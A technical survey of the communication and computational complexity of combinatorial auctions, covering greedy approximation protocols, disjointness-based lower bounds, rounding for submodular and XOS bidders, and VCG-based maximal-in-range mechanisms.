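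Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, cite a report that bidders for timber harvesting rights in New Zealand were almost single-minded, since each typically wanted every site in one area. Choosing the winners is NP-hard, and they also show that, under a standard conjecture, no fast algorithm can guarantee a share of the maximum welfare that shrinks noticeably more slowly than 1/√m as the number of goods m grows.

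The computation is manageable if there are few items. The auctioneer can consider the bidders one by one and record the highest welfare so far for each set of items used. With twenty items and a thousand bidders, this takes about a billion steps, which a laptop can complete in seconds. With forty items, it takes about a million times as many steps.

An auction among gross substitutes bidders can also include a few single-minded bidders with a moderate amount of extra work. With ten of them, the auctioneer can try all 1,024 sets of single-minded winners and, for each, use the linear program to divide the remaining items among the other bidders. Qiu and colleagues proved that large numbers of single-minded bidders make even approximation harder when the other bidders are XOS or subadditive, although single-minded bidders can report their whole valuations.

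The table gives the communication needed for an exact optimum and whether VCG is feasible.

| Valuations | Communication for an exact optimum | Is VCG feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | m numbers per bidder | Yes |
| Gross substitutes | Polynomial in n, m and the bits per value | Yes |
| Submodular, XOS, subadditive | At least (m choose m/2) − 1 bits | No |
| General | At least (m choose m/2) bits | No |
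| Identical items, each further unit worth no more than the last | Polynomial in n, log m and the bits per value | Yes |
| Identical items, any values | At least m numbers; m per bidder are enough | Yes, unless there are very many units |
| Single-minded | m bits and one number per bidder | Communication is cheap, but computation is NP-hard |

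## What short protocols achieve when bidders are honest

A short protocol here means one with polynomial communication. A truthful mechanism is also a protocol, so it cannot guarantee a larger share of the maximum welfare than the best protocol for honest bidders that uses the same amount of communication. The ratios below assume honest bidders, so they are the benchmark for every truthful mechanism.

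### A greedy protocol for general valuations

Selling all the items to the bidder who values the whole set most guarantees a share of 1/n, which is poor when there are many bidders. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham designed a greedy method that does better in that case, and Nisan and Segal describe it as a protocol:

1. Each bidder who has not yet won names the bundle S of unsold items with the highest v(S)/√|S|, where |S| is the number of items in S, and states its value.
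2. The bidder with the highest ratio gets the bundle they named and leaves.
3. The other bidders repeat these steps until none of them wants anything that is left.

The bidders make at most n(n + 1)/2 announcements. With ten bidders, forty items and 30-bit values, that is at most 55 announcements of 70 bits each, or 3,850 bits in total.

Suppose four items, A, B, C and D, are for sale. Bidder 1 wants only A and values it at 6. Bidder 2 values A and B together at 8, B alone at 1 and A alone at nothing. Bidder 3 wants only C and D together and values the pair at 7.

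| Round | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 6/√1 = 6 | A and B: 8/√2 ≈ 5.66 | C and D: 7/√2 ≈ 4.95 | Bidder 1 |
| 2 | has left | B: 1/√1 = 1 | C and D: 4.95 | Bidder 3 |
| 3 | has left | B: 1 | has left | Bidder 2 |

Welfare is 6 + 7 + 1 = 14. The maximum is 15, reached by giving A and B to bidder 2 and the other two items to bidder 3.

Dividing each bid's value by the square root of its number of items is a compromise between two bad rankings. With 100 items, ranking by total value would let a bidder offering 1.01 for all of them beat 100 bidders who each offer 1 for a different item. Ranking by value per item would let a bidder offering 1.01 for one item beat a bidder offering 100 for the whole set. Either mistake loses about 99% of the welfare. With the square root, an offer for all 100 items beats an offer of 1 for a single item only if it exceeds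 10, so in both situations the protocol gets at least about a tenth of the maximum.

To prove a guarantee for every input, let O_i be the bundle that bidder i gets in the best allocation, and S_j the bundle that greedy winner j gets. We assign each O_i that has any value to one greedy winner. If another bidder took an item of O_i before bidder i won anything, we assign O_i to the first winner who did so. Otherwise we assign it to bidder i, who must have won something because O_i was still available.

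When the winner j to whom we assigned O_i won, bidder i was still taking part and could have named O_i. Its ratio was therefore no higher than the winning ratio:

v_i(O_i) ≤ √|O_i| · v_j(S_j)/√|S_j|

The bundles O_i do not overlap, so at most |S_j| of them contain an item of S_j. Winner j's own O_j may be one more, which makes at most |S_j| + 1 bundles for each winner. These contain at most m items altogether, and the square roots of K numbers with a total of at most m add up to at most √(Km). The bundles assigned to j are therefore worth at most

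v_j(S_j) · √(1 + 1/|S_j|) · √m ≤ √(2m) · v_j(S_j)

Adding this up over all winners shows that the greedy protocol is a √(2m)-approximation.

If all bidders are single-minded, O_j contains S_j and is already among the |S_j| overlapping bundles, so the guarantee improves to √m. This guarantee fails for general valuations, although Nisan and Segal state it for them, and a counterexample needs only two items. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 1.1, B at 1 and both together at 1.1, while bidder 2 wants only A and values it at 1. The protocol gives A to bidder 1, and B is worth nothing to bidder 2, so welfare is 1.1 out of a possible 2. The ratio is 1.82, more than √2 ≈ 1.41.

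An auctioneer can run this protocol, ask each bidder for their value for the whole set of items, and choose the allocation with higher welfare. This guarantees welfare within a factor of min(n, √(2m)) of the optimum. Charging VCG payments for the greedy allocation would not keep bidders honest, because the allocation is not exactly optimal.

### Why general valuations allow nothing much better

Nisan and Segal proved that short protocols cannot improve on this guarantee by much. Their proof uses a version of the disjointness problem for n people, each of whom holds a list of numbers between 1 and t. Either some number is on every list, or no number is on more than one list. Jaikumar Radhakrishnan and Venkatesh Srinivasan proved that finding out which is true takes at least ln 2 · t/n bits.

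We turn the lists into an auction using t numbered splits of the items. Each split divides the items into n parts, one for each bidder, and any two parts from different splits share an item. For two bidders and four items, the splits {1, 2} | {3, 4}, {1, 3} | {2, 4} and {1, 4} | {2, 3} have this property. Bidder i values a bundle at 1 if it contains part i of some split on their list, and at 0 otherwise.

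If one split is on every list, each bidder can have their part of it, and the maximum welfare is n. If no split is on two lists, the maximum welfare is 1, because two bidders who both got value 1 would hold parts of different splits, and those parts share an item. A protocol that guarantees more than 1/n of the maximum must reach a welfare above 1 whenever the maximum is n. As in the two-person reduction, one extra bit from each person would then reveal which of the two cases holds.

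Random splits supply a large enough t. Put each item into one of the n parts at random, independently for each split. Two given parts of different splits share a particular item with probability 1/n², so they share none with probability (1 − 1/n²)^m, which is below e^(−m/n²). There are fewer than n²t² pairs of parts to consider. If t is at most e^(m/(2n²))/n, there is some chance that all the pairs share an item, so a suitable family of splits exists. With this t, the minimum for any protocol that beats selling everything as one bundle is

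ln 2 · exp(m/(2n²) − 2 ln n) bits

With five bidders and 1,000 items, the first term of the exponent is 1,000/50 = 20, and the construction uses about 97 million splits. Five numbers are enough to guarantee 20% of the maximum welfare, but guaranteeing 21% takes at least about 13 million bits. With 2,000 items, the 21% guarantee takes at least about 6.5 quadrillion bits.

With ten bidders and 1,000 items, however, the formula gives only one bit. The bound is strong only when n is well below √m. It still limits auctions with more bidders, because all of them except a group slightly smaller than √m might value everything at zero. No short protocol can therefore guarantee a share that shrinks noticeably more slowly than 1/√m, and the greedy protocol is close to the best possible. A bound of the same form holds for randomised protocols, with 5 ln n in place of 2 ln n and a different constant in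 front.

### Auctions in which each item has two possible buyers

Christodoulou and colleagues asked whether the auction becomes easier if only two bidders can buy each item. They model bidders as the vertices of a graph and each item as an edge between its two possible buyers. If any two bidders may share an item, the restriction hardly helps. Even when no two bidders share more than one item, an n^(1−ε)-approximation requires exponential communication for any fixed ε > 0.

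Short protocols can do better on simpler networks. Suppose the auctioneer can divide the bidders into k groups so that no two members of a group compete for an item. Each bidder reports one number, their value for all the items they can buy. The auctioneer then picks the group with the highest total and gives its members everything they can buy. This protocol achieves a k-approximation, and no short protocol can do better for all such networks.

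If the network is a tree (it has no loops), a short protocol finds the exact optimum. Any bidder can be the root. Starting from the bidders furthest out, each bidder announces two numbers: the highest welfare possible in their own branch if they get the item that links them to the next bidder towards the root, and the highest if they don't. To work these out, a bidder needs only their own valuation and the numbers from the bidders one step further out. Each bidder announces only two numbers however many links they have, so VCG works on trees with little communication.

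Once there are loops, short protocols soon fail to maximise welfare exactly. The hard example of Christodoulou and colleagues has two main bidders and a large number N of small ones. Each small bidder shares one item with each main bidder and gets value 8/(3N) from winning both, so the small bidders can contribute 8/3 in total. Each main bidder has a list of sets, each containing half of the small bidders, and gets value 1 if it wins the items it shares with all the small bidders in one of these sets.

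The two main bidders never compete for an item and only need to agree on which small bidders lose out. If one set is on both lists, both main bidders can use it, the other half of the small bidders get what they want, and welfare is 1 + 1 + 4/3 = 10/3. If the lists have no set in common, any two listed sets overlap in only about a quarter of the small bidders, so serving both main bidders leaves about three quarters of the small bidders without what they want. Welfare is at most about 1 + 1 + 2/3 = 8/3. Telling the cases apart is a disjointness problem with exponentially long lists, so no short protocol can beat a ratio of 5/4.

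### Drawing bundles at random

Without complements, short protocols can guarantee a constant share of the maximum, however many items there are. Qiu and colleagues give these ratios for bidders who all belong to one class:

| Valuations | Best known short protocol | Limit for short protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | 2 | 2 |
| XOS | e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.582 | e/(e − 1) |
| Submodular | e/(e − 1) − 10^−5 | 2e/(2e − 1) ≈ 1.225 |

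For submodular bidders, a simple protocol guarantees half the maximum welfare. The auctioneer offers the items one at a time and gives each to the bidder whose value it increases most. The bidders report only nm numbers in total.

The protocols in the table use demand queries to solve the linear program of the previous section, whose value is at least the maximum welfare, and then turn its fractional shares into an ordinary allocation. Feige and Vondrák (2010), in *The Submodular Welfare Problem with Demand Queries*, do this as follows:

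1. Each bidder i draws one bundle at random, choosing S with probability x_i(S), the bidder's share of S in the fractional solution.
2. If only one bidder has drawn an item, that bidder gets it.
3. If several have drawn the same item, a lottery among them decides.

After the first step, the bundles have the same expected total value as the fractional solution, but they may overlap. Let p_i be the probability that bidder i draws a particular item. These probabilities add up to at most 1 over all bidders, because the program hands out no item more than once. If a group A of two or more bidders has drawn the item, bidder k in A wins it with probability

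(1/Σp_i) · (Σ_{i in A, i≠k} p_i/(|A| − 1) + Σ_{i not in A} p_i/|A|)

When there are two bidders and both draw the item, bidder 1 wins with probability p_2/(p_1 + p_2), so the lottery favours the one who was less likely to draw it. These odds give every bidder who draws the item the same chance of keeping it, (1 − Π(1 − p_i))/Σp_i. With n bidders, this chance is at least 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 75% for two bidders and 65% for ten, and approaches 1 − 1/e ≈ 63% as n grows.

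If an XOS bidder keeps each item in the drawn bundle with probability at least q, the expected value of the kept items is at least q times the bundle's value. The kept items are always worth at least their total on the price list that gives the bundle its value. Since each item is kept with probability at least q, that total is on average at least q times the bundle's value, whether or not the lotteries for different items are independent. Expected welfare is therefore at least 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n of the maximum, and the lotteries need no further communication.

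In an example from Feige and Vondrák, four items form a square with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Bidder 1 values a bundle at the largest number of its items in one row, and bidder 2 at the largest number in one column. The fractional solution gives bidder 1 half of each row and bidder 2 half of each column, for a total of 4. When each bidder draws a bundle with these probabilities, bidder 1 gets a row and bidder 2 a column, which always share exactly one item. The bidder who wins that item has value 2 and the other has value 1. Their total of 3 is the true maximum, since a total of 4 would require a row and a column with no item in common. For two XOS bidders, the linear program's value can therefore be 4/3 of the true maximum, and no rounding method can guarantee more than three quarters of the linear program's value.

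### A matching limit for XOS bidders

Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira showed that no short protocol of any kind can beat this guarantee for XOS bidders. Suppose each bidder again holds a list of splits, where each split divides the items at random into n equal parts. Bidder i now values a bundle at the largest number of items it shares with part i of any split on their list. This valuation is XOS, with one price list for each listed split, which prices every item in part i at 1 and the rest at 0.

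If one split is on every list, welfare can reach m. Otherwise, each bidder's value comes from one of their listed parts, and these parts belong to different splits. Each part misses a given item with probability 1 − 1/n, so together they contain only about 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n of the items, and welfare cannot exceed that share of m. A short protocol that guaranteed noticeably more than this share would solve the disjointness problem with few bits.

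The best ratio depends on how many bidders can want the same item, not on the total number of bidders. Christodoulou and colleagues show that if each item has two possible buyers, the best ratio for XOS bidders is 4/3 however many bidders there are, while for subadditive bidders it remains 2.

### The open gap for submodular bidders

A submodular valuation cannot make the values of listed bundles stand out as much. In Nisan and Segal's proof, the values of half-size bundles differed by at most 1/m, so the proof cannot rule out guaranteeing a fixed share of the optimal welfare, however close to 100%. *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (Dobzinski and Vondrák, 2012) constructs submodular valuations in which the difference stays the same size as m grows.

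For two bidders, the construction starts from a valuation that depends only on the number of items in the bundle S. It is v(S) = 1 − (1 − 4|S|/(3m))² for bundles of up to three quarters of the items, where it reaches 1. A half-size bundle is then worth 8/9. The construction raises the valuation smoothly to a peak of 1 around each half-size bundle on the bidder's list. Any two listed bundles share only about half their items, so the raised regions do not overlap and the result is still submodular.

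If both bidders list the same split, each can get a value of 1, for a total of 2. Otherwise, the best allocation gives one bidder a listed half and the other the remaining half, for a total of 1 + 8/9 = 17/9. No short protocol can therefore guarantee more than 17/18 of the maximum welfare for two submodular bidders.

With many bidders, a bundle of m/n items is worth 1 if listed and 3/4 if it is far from every listed bundle. When no split is on two lists, the auctioneer can do no better than serve half the bidders from their listed parts and divide the other items among the rest. The first half then average about 0.787 in value and the others about 0.845, so the overall average is 0.816, or 1 − 1/(2e). Its reciprocal is the limit 2e/(2e − 1) in the table.

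Feige and Vondrák showed that the ratio e/(e − 1) can be improved for submodular bidders. In the earlier example of four items in a square, bidder 1 likes rows and bidder 2 likes columns. Submodularity requires that v({a, d}) + v({a, c}) be at least v({a, c, d}) + v({a}), so if the column {a, c} is worth little to bidder 1, the diagonal {a, d} must be worth a lot. An auctioneer who chooses at random between splitting the items by rows, by columns and by diagonals gets at least 5/6 of the fractional value, compared with 3/4 from drawing and lotteries.

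Feige and Vondrák extended this idea to any number of bidders by letting each bidder draw two bundles and combine parts of them. This improved on a share of 1 − 1/e by only about 10^−12, and a longer proof by Vondrák raised the gain to 10^−5. Even the larger gain is too small to matter in an auction, but it proves that short protocols can guarantee more with demand queries than with value queries, which can guarantee at most 1 − 1/e.

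Short protocols can guarantee just over 63.2% of the maximum welfare for submodular bidders and cannot guarantee more than 81.6%. Nobody appears to have narrowed this gap as of October 2026, when Qiu cited the same two papers for these bounds.

### Subadditive bidders and the effect of single-minded ones

Drawing and lotteries work less well for subadditive bidders, because they may lose more than a proportional share of value when they lose items. In the earlier example, any one of three items was worth 2, any two 3, and all three 5. A bidder who loses one of the three at random keeps each item with probability 2/3 but only 3/5 of the value. Uriel Feige still found a way to round the fractional solution and guarantee half the maximum welfare. Qiu and colleagues note that beating a ratio of 2 takes exponential communication even with two subadditive bidders, so in that case no short protocol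 has a better guarantee than selling everything to the bidder who values the whole set more.

Qiu and colleagues also found that adding bidders with short valuations, such as single-minded ones, worsens the best approximation ratio from 2 to 3 when the other bidders are subadditive and from e/(e − 1) to 2 when they are XOS.

The example for XOS bidders works like the network with two main bidders. The items form a grid, with one row for each XOS bidder and one column for each single-minded bidder. Each single-minded bidder wants their whole column. Each XOS bidder wants items only in their own row, and has a long list of small sets of columns to take them from. The values are scaled so that each group of bidders could contribute a welfare of 1.

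The XOS bidders compete with the single-minded bidders but never with each other. If one small set of columns is on every XOS bidder's list, the XOS bidders can all take their items from those columns. Almost all the single-minded bidders still get complete columns, and welfare is close to 2. A short protocol cannot find that set. If it gives the XOS bidders items from different sets, they take items from most of the columns, and one missing item makes a column worthless to the bidder who wants it. The protocol can then satisfy only one of the two groups, so welfare is about 1.

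A ratio of 3 is easy to achieve for subadditive bidders. The auctioneer finds the best allocation for the bidders with short valuations alone and a 2-approximation for the subadditive bidders alone, then uses whichever gives more welfare. If the first group contributes a to the maximum welfare and the second contributes b, the auctioneer gets at least the larger of a and b/2, which is never less than (a + b)/3. Qiu and colleagues improve the ratio slightly to 3 − 2/n, where n is the number of subadditive bidders, and prove that no short protocol can guarantee a constant ratio below 3 as n grows.

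The same method would give 1 + e/(e − 1) ≈ 2.58 for XOS bidders. To reach 2, Qiu and colleagues first collect the short valuations and treat the bidders who sent them as one large bidder, who also draws a bundle. They then link the lotteries for the different items so that this large bidder wins either the whole bundle or none of it, since single-minded bidders gain nothing from part of what they want. This linking lowers the probability that each bidder keeps a drawn item from 1 − 1/e to 1/2. Both protocols also work when one bidder with a general valuation replaces the single-minded bidders, so one such bidder raises the best ratio no further than many single-minded bidders do.

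## VCG over a restricted set of allocations

An auctioneer might try to save communication by running the greedy protocol and charging VCG payments for the allocation it finds. This fails even with two items. Suppose bidder 1 wants only A and B together and values the pair at 10, bidder 2 wants only A and values it at 8, and bidder 3 wants only B and values it at 1. The greedy protocol compares 10/√2 ≈ 7.07 with 8 and 1, so bidder 2 wins A and bidder 3 then takes B. Welfare is 9, one less than the maximum.

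Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would win the pair and the other bidders would have a total value of 10. With bidder 2, their total value is 1, so bidder 2 pays 10 − 1 = 9 for an item worth 8. If bidder 2 had reported 0 for A, bidder 1 would have won the pair and bidder 2 would have paid nothing. Lehmann and colleagues give a similar example in which the winner bids 10 for one item and pays 11.

### Why bidders lie to an approximate auctioneer

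Bidder 2 raises welfare from 9 to 10 by reporting 0, and keeps the difference because VCG payments tie each bidder's utility to total welfare. The greedy protocol sometimes misses the best allocation, and bidders then gain by misreporting in ways that correct the mistake.

Such lies can raise welfare, but each bidder has to guess how the others will lie. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) gives the example of an auctioneer who always sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would therefore do better to bid just below Bob, but then Bob would do better to bid just below Alice, and so on. If one of them bids below $1 million while the other stays above it, Carol wins.

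Nisan and Ronen suggest that each bidder submit, besides a valuation, a rule that proposes other inputs on which to run the algorithm. The auctioneer keeps the allocation that is best according to the reported valuations. A bidder who knows of a false report that would help can then propose it as an input while still reporting its true valuation. Honesty is optimal only as far as the bidder knows, which is a weaker guarantee than truthfulness.

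### What a truthful mechanism with VCG payments must look like

Nisan and Ronen call an allocation method reasonable if an item that only one bidder wants always goes to that bidder. They proved that a truthful mechanism with VCG payments and a reasonable allocation method always finds the exact optimum.

The main step is to show that such a mechanism must maximise welfare exactly over its range R, the set of allocations it chooses for some reports. Suppose it does not. Then for some valuations v it chooses an allocation with lower welfare than another member of R. Let Y be a member of R with the highest welfare under v, and let w be reports for which the mechanism chooses Y. For each bidder i, let z_i be the same as v_i except that every bundle containing Y_i has a very large value.

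1. Start from w and replace w_i by z_i, one bidder at a time. Suppose the mechanism switched from Y to some X when bidder i changed. Bidder i could still get Y by reporting w_i, so if the mechanism is truthful, bidder i must do better with X. Because of the enormous value, X must give bidder i everything in Y_i, so the advantage of X must come from the other bidders' values. But then a bidder whose true valuation was w_i would also do better with X, and would lie to get it. The mechanism therefore keeps choosing Y.
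2. Now replace z_i by v_i, one bidder at a time. Y remains the best member of R throughout. A bidder with valuation v_i could get Y by reporting z_i, so an honest report must lead to Y as well.

At the end, the reports are v and the mechanism chooses Y, which contradicts the assumption. The proof excludes ties between allocations, which affect a negligible share of valuations, and assumes that values can be arbitrarily large. Nisan and Ronen did not know whether the theorem holds when values have an upper limit.

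If the mechanism sometimes misses the optimum, R must lack some allocation X of all the items. Suppose each bidder i wants only the bundle X_i. No two bidders want the same item, yet the mechanism cannot give everyone their bundle, so someone misses an item that nobody else wants. The greedy protocol would give all of these bidders their bundles. It is therefore reasonable in this case, as most natural methods are, so VCG payments cannot make it truthful.

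### Fixing the set of allocations in advance

The theorem also suggests a repair, called a maximal-in-range mechanism. Before hearing any reports, the auctioneer fixes a set R of allocations. The auctioneer then chooses the allocation in R with the highest reported welfare and charges VCG payments, with W_{−i} also calculated over R. The mechanism is truthful for the same reason as VCG. An honest report leads to the allocation in R that maximises the sum of the bidder's true value and the others' reported values. Any other report also leads to an allocation in R, so it can't produce a higher sum.

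If R in the example contains only the three allocations that give both items to one bidder, bidder 1 wins with a bid of 10 and pays 8. Nobody gains by lying.

VCG over R needs at most n + 1 optimisations, the same bound as VCG over all allocations. *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* (2014) therefore treats Nisan and Ronen's theorem as a way to construct mechanisms. The set R must contain a good allocation for any valuations, and be simple enough that the bidders can find its best allocation by communicating few bits.

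### One bundle, or a few fixed chunks

The simplest choice of R is the set of allocations that give all the items to one bidder. VCG over this set is a second-price auction for all the items together. It guarantees a ratio of n, as the previous section showed for honest bidders, and also a ratio of m, because no allocation gives items to more than m bidders.

The auctioneer can instead divide the items into k chunks and never split a chunk. With 64 items in eight chunks of eight, each bidder reports a value for every combination of chunks, which takes 2^8 − 1 = 255 numbers instead of 2^64 − 1. The auctioneer then finds the best allocation of the chunks exactly. *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions* (Holzman, Kfir-Dahav and colleagues, 2001) showed that bidders in an ordinary VCG auction might adopt this restriction themselves, because if all the others bid only on combinations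 of the same chunks, no bidder gains by bidding on anything else.

The drawback is that bidders who want different items may need the same chunk. Suppose the chunks are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Bidder 1 wants items 1 and 3, bidder 2 wants 2 and 5, and bidder 3 wants 4 and 6. Each bidder values their pair at 1. Any two bidders need a common chunk, so only one can win and welfare is 1, whereas allocating the items individually would give 3.

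Holzman and colleagues showed that k equal chunks guarantee a ratio of at most m/√k. Sort the winners of the best allocation into as few groups as possible, so that no two winners in a group need the same chunk. The auctioneer could serve any one group in full, so the ratio is at most the number of groups. Any two groups must need a common chunk, since otherwise they could be merged. Let h be the smallest number of chunks that any group needs.

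- Every group takes an item from one of those h chunks, which hold hm/k items, so there are at most hm/k groups.
- Every group holds at least h items, so there are at most m/h groups.

The first limit is at most m/√k when h is at most √k, and the second limit is at most m/√k when h is larger. With 64 items and eight chunks, the worst case is h = 3, where the limits are 24 and 21⅓, so the ratio is at most 21⅓. Allocating all the items as a single bundle guarantees only a ratio of 64 when there are many bidders.

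### Many partitions at once

In the six-item example, the chunks {1, 3}, {2, 5} and {4, 6} would have served everyone, but they would fail if the bidders' wishes were different. Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, let the auctioneer use many partitions of the items into chunks. Each bidder reports a value for every combination of chunks in every partition. The auctioneer finds the best allocation within each partition, picks the best of these, and charges VCG payments computed over the whole range.

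The list of partitions should separate every small set of items, meaning that some partition puts each item of the set in a different chunk. The auctioneer can then allocate those items in any way, with the other items in each chunk going to the same bidder. If each of 64 items is put in one of eight chunks at random, eight given items land in different chunks with probability 8!/8^8, or about 1 in 416. There are 4.4 billion sets of eight items. In a list of 10,000 random partitions, the expected number of these sets that no partition separates is about 0.16, so most such lists separate every set of eight.

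Sorting the winners of the best allocation into groups again gives a bound on the ratio. Each group is now either one bidder or several bidders with at most eight items in total. The auctioneer can serve any group in full, by giving everything to a single bidder or by using a partition that separates the group's items. Suppose groups are merged until no two can form a group with at most eight items. At most one group then has four items or fewer, and the others have at least five each, so 64 items allow at most 13 groups and the ratio is at most 13.

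Each bidder reports 2.55 million numbers, but the auctioneer could get the same guarantee from one partition. With 21 chunks, each bidder reports 2.1 million numbers, and the argument for fixed chunks again gives a ratio of 13. The extra partitions help when reports are longer. If each bidder sends about 2^k numbers, one partition guarantees a ratio of order m/√k and cannot guarantee a better one, while many partitions guarantee a ratio of order m/k. If k is a small fixed fraction of m, the ratio is of order √m with one partition and constant with many.

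Qiu and Weinberg do not know a fast way to construct a list that is guaranteed to separate every set. A list of partitions drawn at random does so with high probability. A bad draw would lower welfare, but the mechanism would still be truthful, because the auctioneer fixes the list before the bidders report.

### Subadditive bidders

If bidders have no strong complements, small bundles are useful, and a much shorter report achieves a similar ratio. In a mechanism by Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira, the range R contains the allocations that give everything to one bidder and those that give every bidder at most one item. Each bidder reports m + 1 numbers, one for each item and one for the whole set.

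With 64 items that is 65 numbers, and the ratio is at most 15. At most eight winners in the best allocation can have eight or more items. If these winners contribute a to the maximum welfare, one of them values the whole set at a/8 or more. Every other winner has at most seven items, and since the valuations are subadditive, the best of these items is worth at least a seventh of the bundle. If these winners contribute b, giving each of them their best item yields at least b/7. The mechanism therefore achieves at least the larger of a/8 and b/7, which is never less than (a + b)/15. With m items the ratio is about 2√m, whereas a short protocol for honest subadditive bidders guarantees a ratio of 2.

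Qiu and Weinberg improve the ratio to order √(m/k) with 2^k bits. They divide the items into buckets, assign each bidder to one bucket, and run the many-partition mechanism inside each. In their example with eight items, the buckets are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. Bidder 1 is alone in the first bucket and gets all of it. Bidders 2, 3 and 4 share the second, where bidder 2 gets {5, 7} and bidder 4 gets {6, 8}. No bidder can get a bundle that spans two buckets, such as {1, 2, 5, 6}, and this restriction keeps the reports short.

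Subadditivity limits the welfare lost to this restriction. Suppose there are t buckets and the winners with moderately sized bundles are divided into t groups. The auctioneer can send group i to bucket i, or shift all the groups cyclically by any number of buckets. Over the t possible shifts, each bidder is matched once with each bucket, and so with each part of their optimal bundle. The parts are together worth at least as much as the whole, so some shift preserves at least 1/t of these winners' welfare. If the bucketing is well mixed, a group wants only about k items from any one bucket, few enough for the many-partition mechanism to allocate exactly. Bidders with very large bundles again compete for the whole set.

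### The trade-off between bits and welfare

Qiu and Weinberg also proved that maximal-in-range mechanisms can do little or no better than this. The table gives the ratios, up to constant factors, for 2^k bits of communication, where k is at least of order log m.

| Valuations | Ratio achieved | Lower limit on the ratio | With polynomial communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | m/k | m/k | m/log m |
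| Submodular, XOS, subadditive | √(m/k) | √(m/(k log(m/k))) | between √m/log m and √(m/log m) |

The question is settled for general valuations, but for the other classes a gap of order √(log(m/k)) remains between the mechanism's guarantee and the lower bound. Qiu and Weinberg suspect that the mechanism is already optimal and the lower bound is slightly too weak. They show that any better mechanism would have to communicate in several rounds and use more than value queries, unlike all earlier mechanisms of this type.

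Doubling k squares the communication, but it only halves the ratio for general valuations and improves it by a factor of 1.4 for the other classes.

### Why a good range contains a hard problem

Every maximal-in-range mechanism optimises exactly over its range. If the range includes every way of dividing some set of items between two bidders, the mechanism can solve the two-bidder problem for those items exactly, so Nisan and Segal's lower bound on communication applies. The proof for general valuations shows that any range with a good approximation ratio includes every division of a fairly large set of items.

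Suppose 400 items are split at random into 20 bundles of 20, and each of 20 bidders wants only their own bundle, at a value of 1. The maximum welfare is 20. The single-bundle auction guarantees a ratio of 20, so a mechanism with a better guarantee must achieve a welfare above 1 for every possible split, which means serving at least two bidders.

There are 190 pairs of bidders, so some pair wins together in at least 1/190 of the splits. These splits can be grouped by the 40 items in the pair's two bundles. For some choice of the 40 items, the range must contain at least 1/190 of the (40 choose 20) ways to divide them equally between the two bidders, which is over 725 million divisions.

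By the Sauer-Shelah lemma in combinatorics, if a collection of subsets of N items has more than (N choose 0) + (N choose 1) + … + (N choose d − 1) members, there are d items that the collection divides in all 2^d ways. For N = 40 and d = 10 this sum is about 374 million, less than 725 million, so the range contains every division of some ten items between the two bidders. If the other bidders value nothing and the other items have no value, the mechanism finds the exact optimum for these ten items, which takes at least (10 choose 5) = 252 bits of communication. With 4,000 items and 20 bidders, the same calculation gives at least 160 such items and a minimum above 10^46 bits.

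In general, a ratio of m/k requires the range to contain every division of some set of items whose size is proportional to k, so the communication is exponential in k.

Mossel, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2009), in *VC v. VCG*, introduced this kind of argument for auctions to prove limits on computation. Dughmi, Fu and Kleinberg (2018), in *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms*, considered bidders who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values, up to a cap, like the one with values 2, 2 and 4 and a cap of 4. For a fixed number of such bidders, fast algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the maximum welfare. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, however, no fast maximal-in-range mechanism can guarantee noticeably more than 1/n of the maximum, which the single bundle already achieves.

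Submodular bidders need a different argument because a range that guarantees a good approximation may contain all divisions only of much smaller sets of items. Daniely, Schapira and Shahaf (2014), in *Inapproximability of Truthful Mechanisms via Generalizations of the VC Dimension*, proved a lower bound of about m^(1/3) on the approximation ratio. This improved on an earlier m^(1/6) but is well short of the √m that known mechanisms achieve. Qiu and Weinberg look for a weaker structure, a large set of items in which each item has two possible recipients, who may differ from item to item, and the range contains every combination of these choices.

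The proof treats the bidders as points and each item as a link between the bidders who could receive it, then picks out a well-connected part of this network. It draws a long random list of allocations from that part. If two groups of bidders take their bundles from different allocations on the list, they almost certainly claim some item twice. Each bidder privately receives a selection from the list and slightly prefers the bundles in it, with submodular values like those in Nisan and Segal's proof. All the bidders can get a bundle they prefer only if some allocation is in every selection. Determining whether there is one is the disjointness problem, which takes a number of bits proportional to the length of the list, about 2 raised to a constant multiple of k/log(m/k).

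### Affine maximisers

Weights and bonuses make VCG somewhat more general. An affine maximiser has a positive weight c_i for each bidder and a fixed bonus b(A), possibly negative, for each allocation A in its range. It chooses the allocation that maximises

b(A) + Σ c_i v_i(A_i)

The payments work as in VCG, except that the auctioneer calculates the others' loss from this weighted sum and divides it by c_i. Bidder i's utility, multiplied by c_i, is then the weighted sum minus a term that bidder i can't influence, so honest reporting is optimal.

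Suppose one item is for sale, and bidder 1 has weight 2 while bidder 2 has weight 1. If they value the item at 6 and 10, bidder 1 wins, because the weighted values are 12 and 10, and pays 10/2 = 5. An auction with a reserve price is also an affine maximiser. If all bidders have weight 1 and leaving the item unsold earns a bonus of 4, the highest bidder wins only with a bid above 4, and pays the larger of 4 and the second-highest bid.

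Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that affine maximisers are the only truthful rules in some settings. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) states the theorem for settings with at least three possible outcomes, where each participant may value each outcome at any real number. In these settings, every deterministic truthful rule that can reach all the outcomes is an affine maximiser.

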